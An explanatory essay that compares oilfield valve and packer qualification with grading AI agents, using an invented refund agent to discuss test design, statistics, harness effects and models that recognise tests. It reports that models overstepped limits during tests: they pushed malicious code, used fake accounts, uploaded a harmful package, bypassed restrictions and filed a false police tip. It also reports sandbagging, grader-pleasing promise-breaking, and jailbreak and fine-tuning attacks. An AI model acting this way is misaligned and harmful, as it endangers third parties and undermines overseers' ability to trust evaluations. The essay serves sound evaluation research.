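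In this test, the testers try to elicit the agent's worst behaviour rather than its best performance. How often they repeat a message matters because the agent may respond differently each time. If a message succeeds one time in 100, a tester who sends it once has a 99 percent chance of missing the problem, while an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

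Test designers can also raise the severity without an attacker. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a task along with safe and harmful tools, then sends messages that put it under increasing pressure to finish. The refund test could use customers who become increasingly insistent after the agent turns them down.

### Four grades for one agent

A higher R number means a harder test, and each grade includes all the tests for the grades below it:

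| Grade | Messages | Testers | What the testers know | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Ordinary requests, including insistent customers who don't qualify | 1 person, 8 hours | What any customer knows | 0 failures in 300 runs |
| R2 | Hostile instructions from a published collection | 1 person, 40 hours | What any customer knows | 0 failures in 300 runs |
| R3 | New hostile instructions, written without trying them on the agent first | 2 security specialists, 160 hours in total | What any customer knows | 0 failures in 3,000 runs |
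| R4 | New hostile instructions, revised after each attempt | 4 security specialists, 640 hours in total | The agent's instructions, settings and logs as well | 0 failures in 3,000 runs, and none while the testers are experimenting |

One run is one complete conversation. The agent fails if it tries to pay more than $100, refund an order that doesn't qualify, or refund somebody else's order. The testers create the orders, so they know the right answer in every case.

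R1 has no attacker because agents can go wrong without one. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, lists attempts at unauthorised actions among the risks that need no attacker. R2 is still fairly easy to pass because the supplier can read the published collection and prepare the agent for it.

The table is missing a requirement that the agent pay valid refunds. Without one, an agent that refused every refund would pass all four grades, just as a valve rusted shut might pass a leak test. API 6A deals with this by requiring technicians to open the valve. Grades R1 to R4 could similarly require the agent to pay at least 95 percent of the valid requests in the R1 test and to use the same settings in every other test. Otherwise, the supplier could use a lenient version for the valid requests and a strict one for the hostile messages.

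The laboratory should take the results from the payment records rather than ask another AI model to grade the conversations, because the agent might be good at satisfying the grader. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted.

Running the conversations would probably cost little, because many copies of the agent can work at once, but the specialists' time for R4 would cost $96,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. A shop that can lose at most $300 per conversation might sensibly settle for R2 or R3.

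If every agent on the market failed R4, the grade would not help anyone choose between them. The laboratory could then report how long the specialists took to succeed against each one. An agent that lasted 400 hours is probably harder to attack than one that lasted two, although a different team might have been quicker with both.

### What do 3,000 clean runs prove?

The zero-failure formula used earlier for valves gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 percent after 300 runs without a failure and about 0.1 percent after 3,000. An agent that passed the longer test could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses, and if each failure cost $100, the shop would lose $100,000. The laboratory would need about three million runs without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

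The bound applies only to messages like those in the test. For R1, the laboratory could choose 300 messages at random from the shop's records, and the result would be a fair guide to next month's ordinary customers, provided they ask for similar things. No such list exists for hostile messages. The laboratory can draw 3,000 cases at random from those its specialists wrote, but the bound then applies only to the kinds of messages the specialists thought of, and a real attacker may think of something else.

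Khlaaf objects to using failure statistics for software. A metal part can break at random, but a software failure is systematic, meaning that it comes from the design and will recur until someone changes the design. This is a good reason to be careful with the bound, but not to discard it. If one kind of message always defeats the agent, a random draw can still show that such messages are rare in the pool, though not that they will stay rare once attackers know about them. An attacker who finds one will send it repeatedly, and the failure rate for that person's messages could be close to 100 percent.

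The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the specialists have 30 basic ideas, and a program turns each into 100 messages by changing the names, products and wording. If the agent responds the same way to every version of an idea, the laboratory has in effect run only 30 tests. Thirty passes give an upper bound of about 10 percent on the chance that the agent gives in to the next new idea, compared with 0.1 percent for 3,000 independent passes. A grade should therefore set a minimum number of different ideas as well as a number of runs.

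Retaking the test can also weaken the result. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure. If the supplier takes the test 14 times, making small changes between attempts that have no real effect, the chance of at least one pass rises to 51 percent. The laboratory should write new messages for each attempt and record every failed attempt in its report.

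A limit of zero failures would also fail some good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs would have about a one-in-four chance of failing a 3,000-run test. If the laboratory did about 4,750 runs and allowed one failure, the upper bound would still be 0.1 percent, but this agent's chance of passing would rise from 74 to 92 percent. The packer standard similarly lets a V1 packer leak a little gas. One stray payment may be tolerable for the refund agent, but if a single error could kill someone, a buyer would probably want to know what caused the error before accepting a pass.

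### One model, two scores

A model's score also depends on the software around it, known as the harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what information carries over from one step to the next.

ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much this matters. It puts a model into simple games without explaining the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The foundation also uses an adapted harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores for models current in November 2026:

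| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score reported |

Astra gets a perfect score in the adapted harness but misses nearly a third of the marks in the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 beats Astra in the standard harness, but its 81.2 percent would look poor beside the scores in the right-hand column. A buyer who compared one supplier's adapted score with another's standard score could easily choose the wrong model.

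More reasoning effort did not make up for the difference between the harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the previous Astra model at six levels of reasoning effort. The model scored 96.7 percent at the lowest setting with the adapted harness, but 62.7 percent at the highest setting with the standard one. In the standard harness, it did worse with low effort (17.5 percent) than with none (35.2 percent).

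OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July 2026, when its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8 percent. According to The Decoder, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and let the model condense its history. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup allows fair comparisons between companies. Both are right, and ARC Prize now publishes clearly labeled results from both harnesses.

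The rules for repeating a test can also be part of the setup. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used their own harness to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from about 13 percent to 95 percent. If the model scored below 80 on a game, they ran it again with more reasoning effort and kept the better score. Keeping the better score is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but in the refund test it would hide failures, so the laboratory has to keep the worst result.

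For the refund agent, the grade would have to specify the exact model version, instructions, tools, reasoning effort and memory, as well as any filter that screens messages before the agent reads them. A better memory might help the agent recognise a customer it has already refused, but it might also carry a hostile instruction from one step into the next. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that memory can greatly change a model's performance in games, but they don't show whether it makes an agent safer. A supplier that offers the agent with and without memory should therefore have both versions tested.

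## Does one AI test result cover other cases?

Testing every version of a product is expensive, and equipment manufacturers avoid much of that cost because one passed test also covers other cases. A valve that passes at 10,000 psi also qualifies at 5,000. A packer that seals at both ends of its temperature range can work anywhere in between, and API's scaling rules extend a valve test to neighbouring sizes. If AI results carried over like this, a shop could rely on one test of its refund agent for easier requests, untested messages and the agent's next version.

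### Do hard tests cover easy ones?

A steel body that holds 10,000 psi will also hold 5,000 because stress rises with pressure. Seals can hold at high pressure and still leak at low pressure, which is why PR2 has separate low-pressure tests. For AI models, passing a hard test predicts success on easier ones even less reliably.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested several families of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, with questions ranked by how hard people would find them. The models did worse on harder questions, but even the best of them got some easy ones wrong, so no level of difficulty was low enough to be safe. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but their performance is still uneven.

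OpenAI called its November 2026 report on its own coding agents *Research acceleration* (2026), with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often the agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Task | Period in 2026 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
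| Writing code that runs models for users | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% |

Roughly doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, while success rates for the two kinds of work differed by 54 points. A grade that ranked tests only by length would miss most of the variation in these results. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the figures don't show how the agents would do on a random sample. The researchers may have kept the long tasks least suited to agents for themselves, which would make the agents look better at long tasks than they are.

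According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found a different kind of unevenness. Models kept improving at work that software can check, such as coding. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can quickly say what the correct answer is.

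The safest approach is to run the easier tests too, rather than assume that a hard test covers them. Packer grade V2 ranks above V3 but omits V3's temperature cycle, whereas each of the invented R grades includes every test from the grades below it. This adds little work, since R1 and R2 together need 48 hours of testers' time, compared with 640 for R4.

### What lies between two test points?

Suppose a packer seals in tests at 200°F and 350°F, but nobody has tested it at 275°F. Engineers know that rubber shrinks steadily and gradually stiffens as it cools, so at 275°F the packer's rubber seal should press on the casing with a force between the forces at the two tested temperatures.

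This would be wrong if the rubber changed abruptly somewhere in between. Rubber does change abruptly at its glass transition, where it turns hard and stops springing back. For the usual oilfield rubbers this happens far below 200°F, at a temperature a laboratory can measure. Engineers can therefore use two tests and the known physics of rubber to defend their claim about the untested middle of the range.

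Two prompts, the texts that users give a model, have no clear midpoint. If one customer asks for a refund on a lamp and another on a pair of headphones, no message is halfway between the two. There is some reason to expect similar results for both, because a model turns text into numbers and usually gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. But nothing limits how much the answer can change when the wording changes slightly.

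In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the questions the same and changed only the formatting, such as the spacing and punctuation around the labels. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the best and worst formats differed by as much as 76 percentage points in accuracy. Current models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but a tester would have to measure that too.

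Languages have produced equally large gaps. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave useful help with fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English, but an attacker who could try several of these languages succeeded with 79 percent. Nobody could have predicted this from tests in English and French, because Zulu does not lie between them on any relevant scale. Restricting the refund agent to English is therefore sensible.

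Random sampling, as in R1, can partly replace the physics, but only for messages like those in the shop's records.

### Is a long task just several short ones?

Task length at least provides a scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the chance of success at any task length, including untested lengths. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

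A simple theory would let engineers go further. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, then doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. The OpenAI figures allow a rough check, using the success rate on two- to four-hour tasks to predict the rate on tasks twice as long:

| Month | 2 to 4 hours | Prediction for 4 to 8 hours | OpenAI's estimate for 4 to 8 hours |
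|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

The agents did much better on the longer tasks than the theory predicts. They may notice and correct some of their mistakes, or researchers may have been more selective about which long tasks they gave them. Results on the short tasks were therefore a poor predictor of results on the long ones. Estimating success on four-hour tasks from results on both shorter and longer tasks is safer, though the estimate is still an average over very different kinds of work.

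The data are also sparse for long tasks, where they matter most. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how uncertainty about human times affects the models' horizons. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 10 hours could be about four hours or 23.

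The growth rate is much more certain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect how fast the horizons grow. ErnestScribbler could not check whether the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which could have distorted the trend.

### Does the test measure the right thing?

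Whether a result carries over also depends on whether the test measures what its name suggests, a property researchers call validity. A packer test has high validity because 10,000 psi is the same quantity in a laboratory as in a well. A score for "reasoning" or "safety", however, stands for something nobody can measure directly.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure an ability that had no clear, agreed definition. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell a real difference from chance.

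When METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it warned that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark and real-world performance. He converted models' scores on an index of benchmarks into METR-style horizons and compared these with the tasks that agents completed inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

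If packers had the same problem, one that held 10,000 psi in the laboratory might hold only about 300 psi in a well. But the benchmark and company figures that Naam compares differ in more than realism. The benchmark figures come from a conversion, and the companies' figures depend on what their staff delegated and what counted as success. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but differences in method alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

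A test is easier to make valid when it is the job itself. The refund test uses the shop's own rules and counts payments, so its result needs less interpretation than a general score for honesty or good judgment. However, we can infer little from that result about any other job.

### From one model to its relatives

Companies rarely use a model exactly as its developer tested it. They may fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own examples), compress it to make it cheaper to run, or connect it to tools. Researchers have tested how each of these changes affects safety.

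Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples. The training cost less than 20 cents. Separately, they fine-tuned the original model on a common set of harmless instructions, as an ordinary customer might, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5 percent to more than 30 percent.

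The effect of fine-tuning can spread far beyond the subject of the training. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. About 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training examples kept the same code but had users ask for insecure code for a computer security class.

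Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, applied five compression methods to three models and checked eight aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and privacy. Compressing a model by storing each of its numbers in four bits instead of 16 preserved most of the results. Using three bits made them much worse, and so did deleting half the numbers. A test of the full model might therefore cover the four-bit version but not the three-bit one.

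The same model can produce a different test result when it is given tools. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (2024), Kumar, Lau and colleagues gave models control of a web browser and asked for 100 kinds of harmful behaviour. Models that refused such requests in a chat window often carried them out in the browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100, and one based on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63.

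These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Even so, a rule like API's, under which a manufacturer retests a valve after a "substantive" change, would be difficult to write for AI systems. A valve engineer can usually say which parts a change affects, but in these experiments ten examples did great damage, four-bit compression did little damage, and the stated purpose of some code mattered more than the code itself. A developer who skipped a retest because a change looked small would sometimes miss serious damage.

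### The EU's similar-model rule

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless lets developers carry results from one model to another. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. The rule resembles API's product family:

| | API 6A product family | EU similar-model rule |
|---|---|---|
| What must match | Design principles and stress limits | The ways in which the model could cause serious harm |
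| How far a result carries | Any lower pressure rating, and one size up or down | Models that score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, within a small margin |
| What rules it out | A substantive change to the design | A known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk |
| Who decides | The manufacturer | The developer |

If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators for the risk in question. The developer may also not need to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives it as one reason the code focuses on the most advanced models.

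That focus is reasonable because if a large model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, a weaker model from the same developer probably can't either, and fully assessing both would waste evaluators' time. The *Code of Practice* (2025) uses similar reasoning about theft. Its security commitment exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

The rule is weaker when the danger comes from poor safeguards rather than high ability. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless instructions, it complied with harmful requests more often, and a benchmark of scientific knowledge would not have detected the change. Under the EU rule, a known weakening of the safeguards would disqualify a model, but the developer has to look for it first. The developer could do this with little effort by repeating a sample of the safeguard tests on each new model.

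API can use a calculation to show why a result carries over, since a larger valve with the same proportions has the same stress. The EU rule relies only on benchmark scores and the developer's knowledge of its own models. Its scope is also narrow, because the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to developers of models that pose systemic risk, "and not AI systems". If a supplier replaces the model in the refund agent with a "similarly safe" one, the shop still has to find out whether the new agent follows its refund rules.

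### How long does a result last?

A DNV certificate is normally valid for three to five years. When DNV (2023) launched its recommended practices for AI, it warned that a certificate for an AI system "could be invalidated with each collected data point". DNV therefore wants AI systems checked at least as often as they change.

The warning applies to a system that keeps learning while people use it. Many AI products do not, because the developer fixes the model's weights before release. A new customer message does not change those weights, but it may show that customers have started asking for something the test did not cover.

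But a result can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because attackers get better AI tools. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three years, the shortest normal life of a DNV certificate. Somebody attacking the refund agent next year will probably have a much better AI assistant than the specialists who tested it had, though a tenfold longer horizon does not make an attacker ten times as dangerous.

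People also find better ways to use old models, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3. A test that found no dangerous ability in January may therefore understate what someone can do with the same model in June.

Tests also become saturated. In July, OpenAI complained about a score of 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness. By November, the leading model scored 81.2 percent on that harness. METR ran into saturation with Claude Opus 4.5. On the original set of tasks, the upper limit of the model's estimated horizon was 4.4 times the central estimate. Adding longer tasks reduced this to 2.3 times, which is still a wide margin.

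Some tests remain useful after saturation. If all the packers on the market pass V3, a buyer still knows from the grade that each one survived a temperature cycle. R1 would also remain useful if every refund agent passed it. Saturation is harmful when a developer relies on a low score to argue that a model is not dangerous. Once models score near the top, the developer can no longer make that argument and needs a harder test.

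### Fixing the version and testing again

Developers can make one test result cover more cases by numbering each version of a model and never altering that version. Copies of a fixed model have identical parameters, whereas two valves from one production line always differ slightly. A certificate for version 4.1 of the refund agent could therefore apply to every copy, provided the instructions, tools and other settings are also the same.

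This works only if the shop has some control over the model version. If the shop uses the model over the internet, the supplier might update or withdraw it, so the contract should require notice and enough time to test the replacement.

After a change, software can rerun the saved tests with little effort. A rerun of 300 conversations has a 95 percent chance of catching an update that makes the agent fail in one conversation in 100, but only a 26 percent chance if it fails in one in 1,000. A short rerun can therefore catch a frequent fault but cannot renew a result based on 3,000 runs. Saved messages lose value if the supplier has used them to improve the agent, so the specialists have to write new ones from time to time.

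The parts of a grade could therefore expire at different times. The shop might keep its R1 result until the agent or the mix of customers changes, but repeat R4 every six months even if the agent hasn't changed, because attackers will have better tools by then.

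## What if the system reacts to being tested?

Unlike a packer in a test cell, an AI model can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and it may behave differently when it does.

Some car makers have sold cars that react to being tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software relied partly on the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on rollers. The emissions controls worked fully in the laboratory, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars had the software. Seven makers of truck engines had settled similar US claims in 1998.

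Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. The official test was easy to detect because every laboratory followed the same published procedure. In 2017 the EU began requiring road tests of new models as well.

Volkswagen's engineers designed its software to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI model could develop a similar difference during training without anyone intending it, and there would be no line of code for an inspector to find.

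### How often do models recognise a test?

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed a model each record and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

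They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top.

A model that scores about 0.88 might correctly flag 80 percent of tests and mistake 20 percent of real conversations for tests. Suppose it behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and misbehaved in 1 percent of the conversations it didn't flag. It would then misbehave in 0.2 percent of tests and 0.8 percent of real conversations, so testing would understate the real rate of misbehavior by a factor of four.

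That is close to a worst case, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted. Their records of real use also came from public collections, which probably differ from any one company's traffic. But a model could hide its awareness by answering dishonestly, which they did not test for.

Models' ability to recognise tests seems to be growing. In each of the three commercial model families that Li and colleagues tested, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability rises steadily with size across 15 models, the largest about 260 times the size of the smallest. Future models may therefore easily recognise a test that today's models rarely recognise.

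Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. Li and colleagues report that this measure of awareness rose from 20 to 80 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these counts are a minimum.

Researchers can also record a model's internal activity on test prompts and real prompts, then train a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes scored above 0.7, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, for all six models it covers. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes test prompts from real ones, but not that they use it.

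### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, separates whether the model recognizes a test from whether it then behaves differently. The model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects", though it considered the trend worth watching.

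Experiments on the models' internal activity provide stronger evidence that awareness of being tested can matter. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the patterns associated with being tested. These experiments show that the patterns can influence behaviour, but not how much they influence it in an ordinary evaluation.

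A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A low pressure reading in a packer test is bad for the manufacturer, but a low score in a test for dangerous abilities lets the developer release a model with fewer safeguards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic system card that documents a Mythos model deliberately submitting a worse solution than it could have. One case is little evidence of how common this is, but it means that evaluators cannot assume a low score reflects a lack of ability. Even an audit at AAL-4, the top AI Assurance Level, would not necessarily expose a deceptive model, because it is designed for companies that try to deceive auditors.

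### Models that learn to favour the grader

Developers train many models by having an automated grader score their work and reinforcing whatever scores well. They hope a model learns to do what they and its users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever seems likely to score well. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model learned.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies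 a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences more on neutral matters such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, an open-weight OpenAI model trained to cheat on its tests shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

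Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training other models to please a known party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time. The main limitation is that the o3 versions were not finished products. Safety training might have reduced the effect or taught the models that graders like honesty.

The researchers trained the beliefs into the models because a model may recognize a preference stated in its instructions as part of a test. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. An evaluator who looked only at the result would have concluded that the model put users first.

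This is a particular problem for a published grade because a supplier that wants an R4 label for its refund agent has an incentive to train the agent on R4-style tests. The agent might earn the grade by learning the shop's refund rules, which would protect the shop. But it could also earn the grade, without protecting the shop, by learning what an R4 test looks like and what its grader rewards.

### When a harder test reveals less

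In the packer standard, a harder test normally gives the buyer more information. For AI this holds only if the harder test is not also much easier to recognise. Take two invented tests of 300 runs each, given to an agent that never misbehaves when it recognises a test:

| | Mild test | Harsh test |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate when the agent does not recognise the test | 2% | 4% |
| Share of runs in which it recognises the test | 20% | 95% |
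| Failure rate in the test overall | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 300 runs | 99% | 45% |

The harsh situations are twice as likely to make the agent fail, but the agent is far more likely to pass the harsh test than the milder one because it more often recognises that it is being tested. The harsh test would be better only if the agent recognised it in fewer than 60 percent of runs.

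A long test also provides weaker evidence if the agent recognises that it is being tested. In the earlier example, 3,000 runs without a failure gave an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate. If the agent recognised 95 percent of those runs as tests, only the other 150 would show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound would rise to 2 percent.

Anthropic chose not to publish some test results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in full because the model's responses often included comments that the scenarios looked like tests. Willison (2025) quotes the system card, which describes extreme scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

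Claude Mythos Preview fits the same pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model considered whether it was in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The figure was higher in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system, such as those where a model might resist shutdown.

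But harshness may not be the main cue, since artificial tests seem easy to recognise whether they are harsh or mild. The models that Li and colleagues studied also recognised ordinary benchmarks, and three leading models gave many of these an average score above 0.83 out of 1. A general-knowledge quiz is mild, but few real users send a long series of neatly worded multiple-choice questions.

If the system reacts to being tested, test designers could avoid part of the problem by raising the attack potential, the effort behind each hostile message, without making the messages look less natural. R4, in which specialists write new messages, might then be harder to recognise than R2, which uses a published collection that the model may have seen in training. A grade could also require the laboratory to measure how often the agent recognises the test and to report that figure beside the result.

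### When the test itself does harm

AI tests can also harm people outside the laboratory. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

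In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four similar accidents in its own testing, in which models attacked real systems during exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To find out whether this explained its behaviour, Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

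AISI's investigators found much the same in simulated copies of their own test. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises deserves less weight, because the model may be behaving well because it recognises the test.

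In Anthropic's simulated copy of its incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models were willing to do so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the evaluation.

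In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases, in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server through a software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

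An ordinary task can go wrong. On July 18, for example, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later.

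Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic had already built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

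### Containing gas and containing an agent

Packer laboratories also have to contain their tests, especially those with gas. Ten litres of nitrogen at 10,000 psi store roughly 1.5 million joules, about as much as a third of a kilogram of TNT. The same volume of water at that pressure stores only about 11,000 joules, because water hardly compresses. A specimen that bursts under gas pressure can therefore throw metal across a room. Laboratories commonly test with liquid first, put gas tests in a pit or behind heavy walls, and keep staff outside while the specimen is under pressure.

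The walls of a test pit have to work even if the packer fails. AISI now applies the same principle to AI, holding that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Engineers can calculate the largest possible burst and build the pit for it, but an AI agent can try one way out after another, so the people who contain it have to find the weak points before it does.

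Containment can also spoil an AI test, whereas a steel wall around a packer test cell does not change the pressure on the seal. Replacing the internet with a limited copy changes what the agent sees, and missing pages or implausible replies may reveal the test. Laboratories therefore have to spend money making the copy convincing or accept that a pass is weaker evidence.

### What can evaluators do about it?

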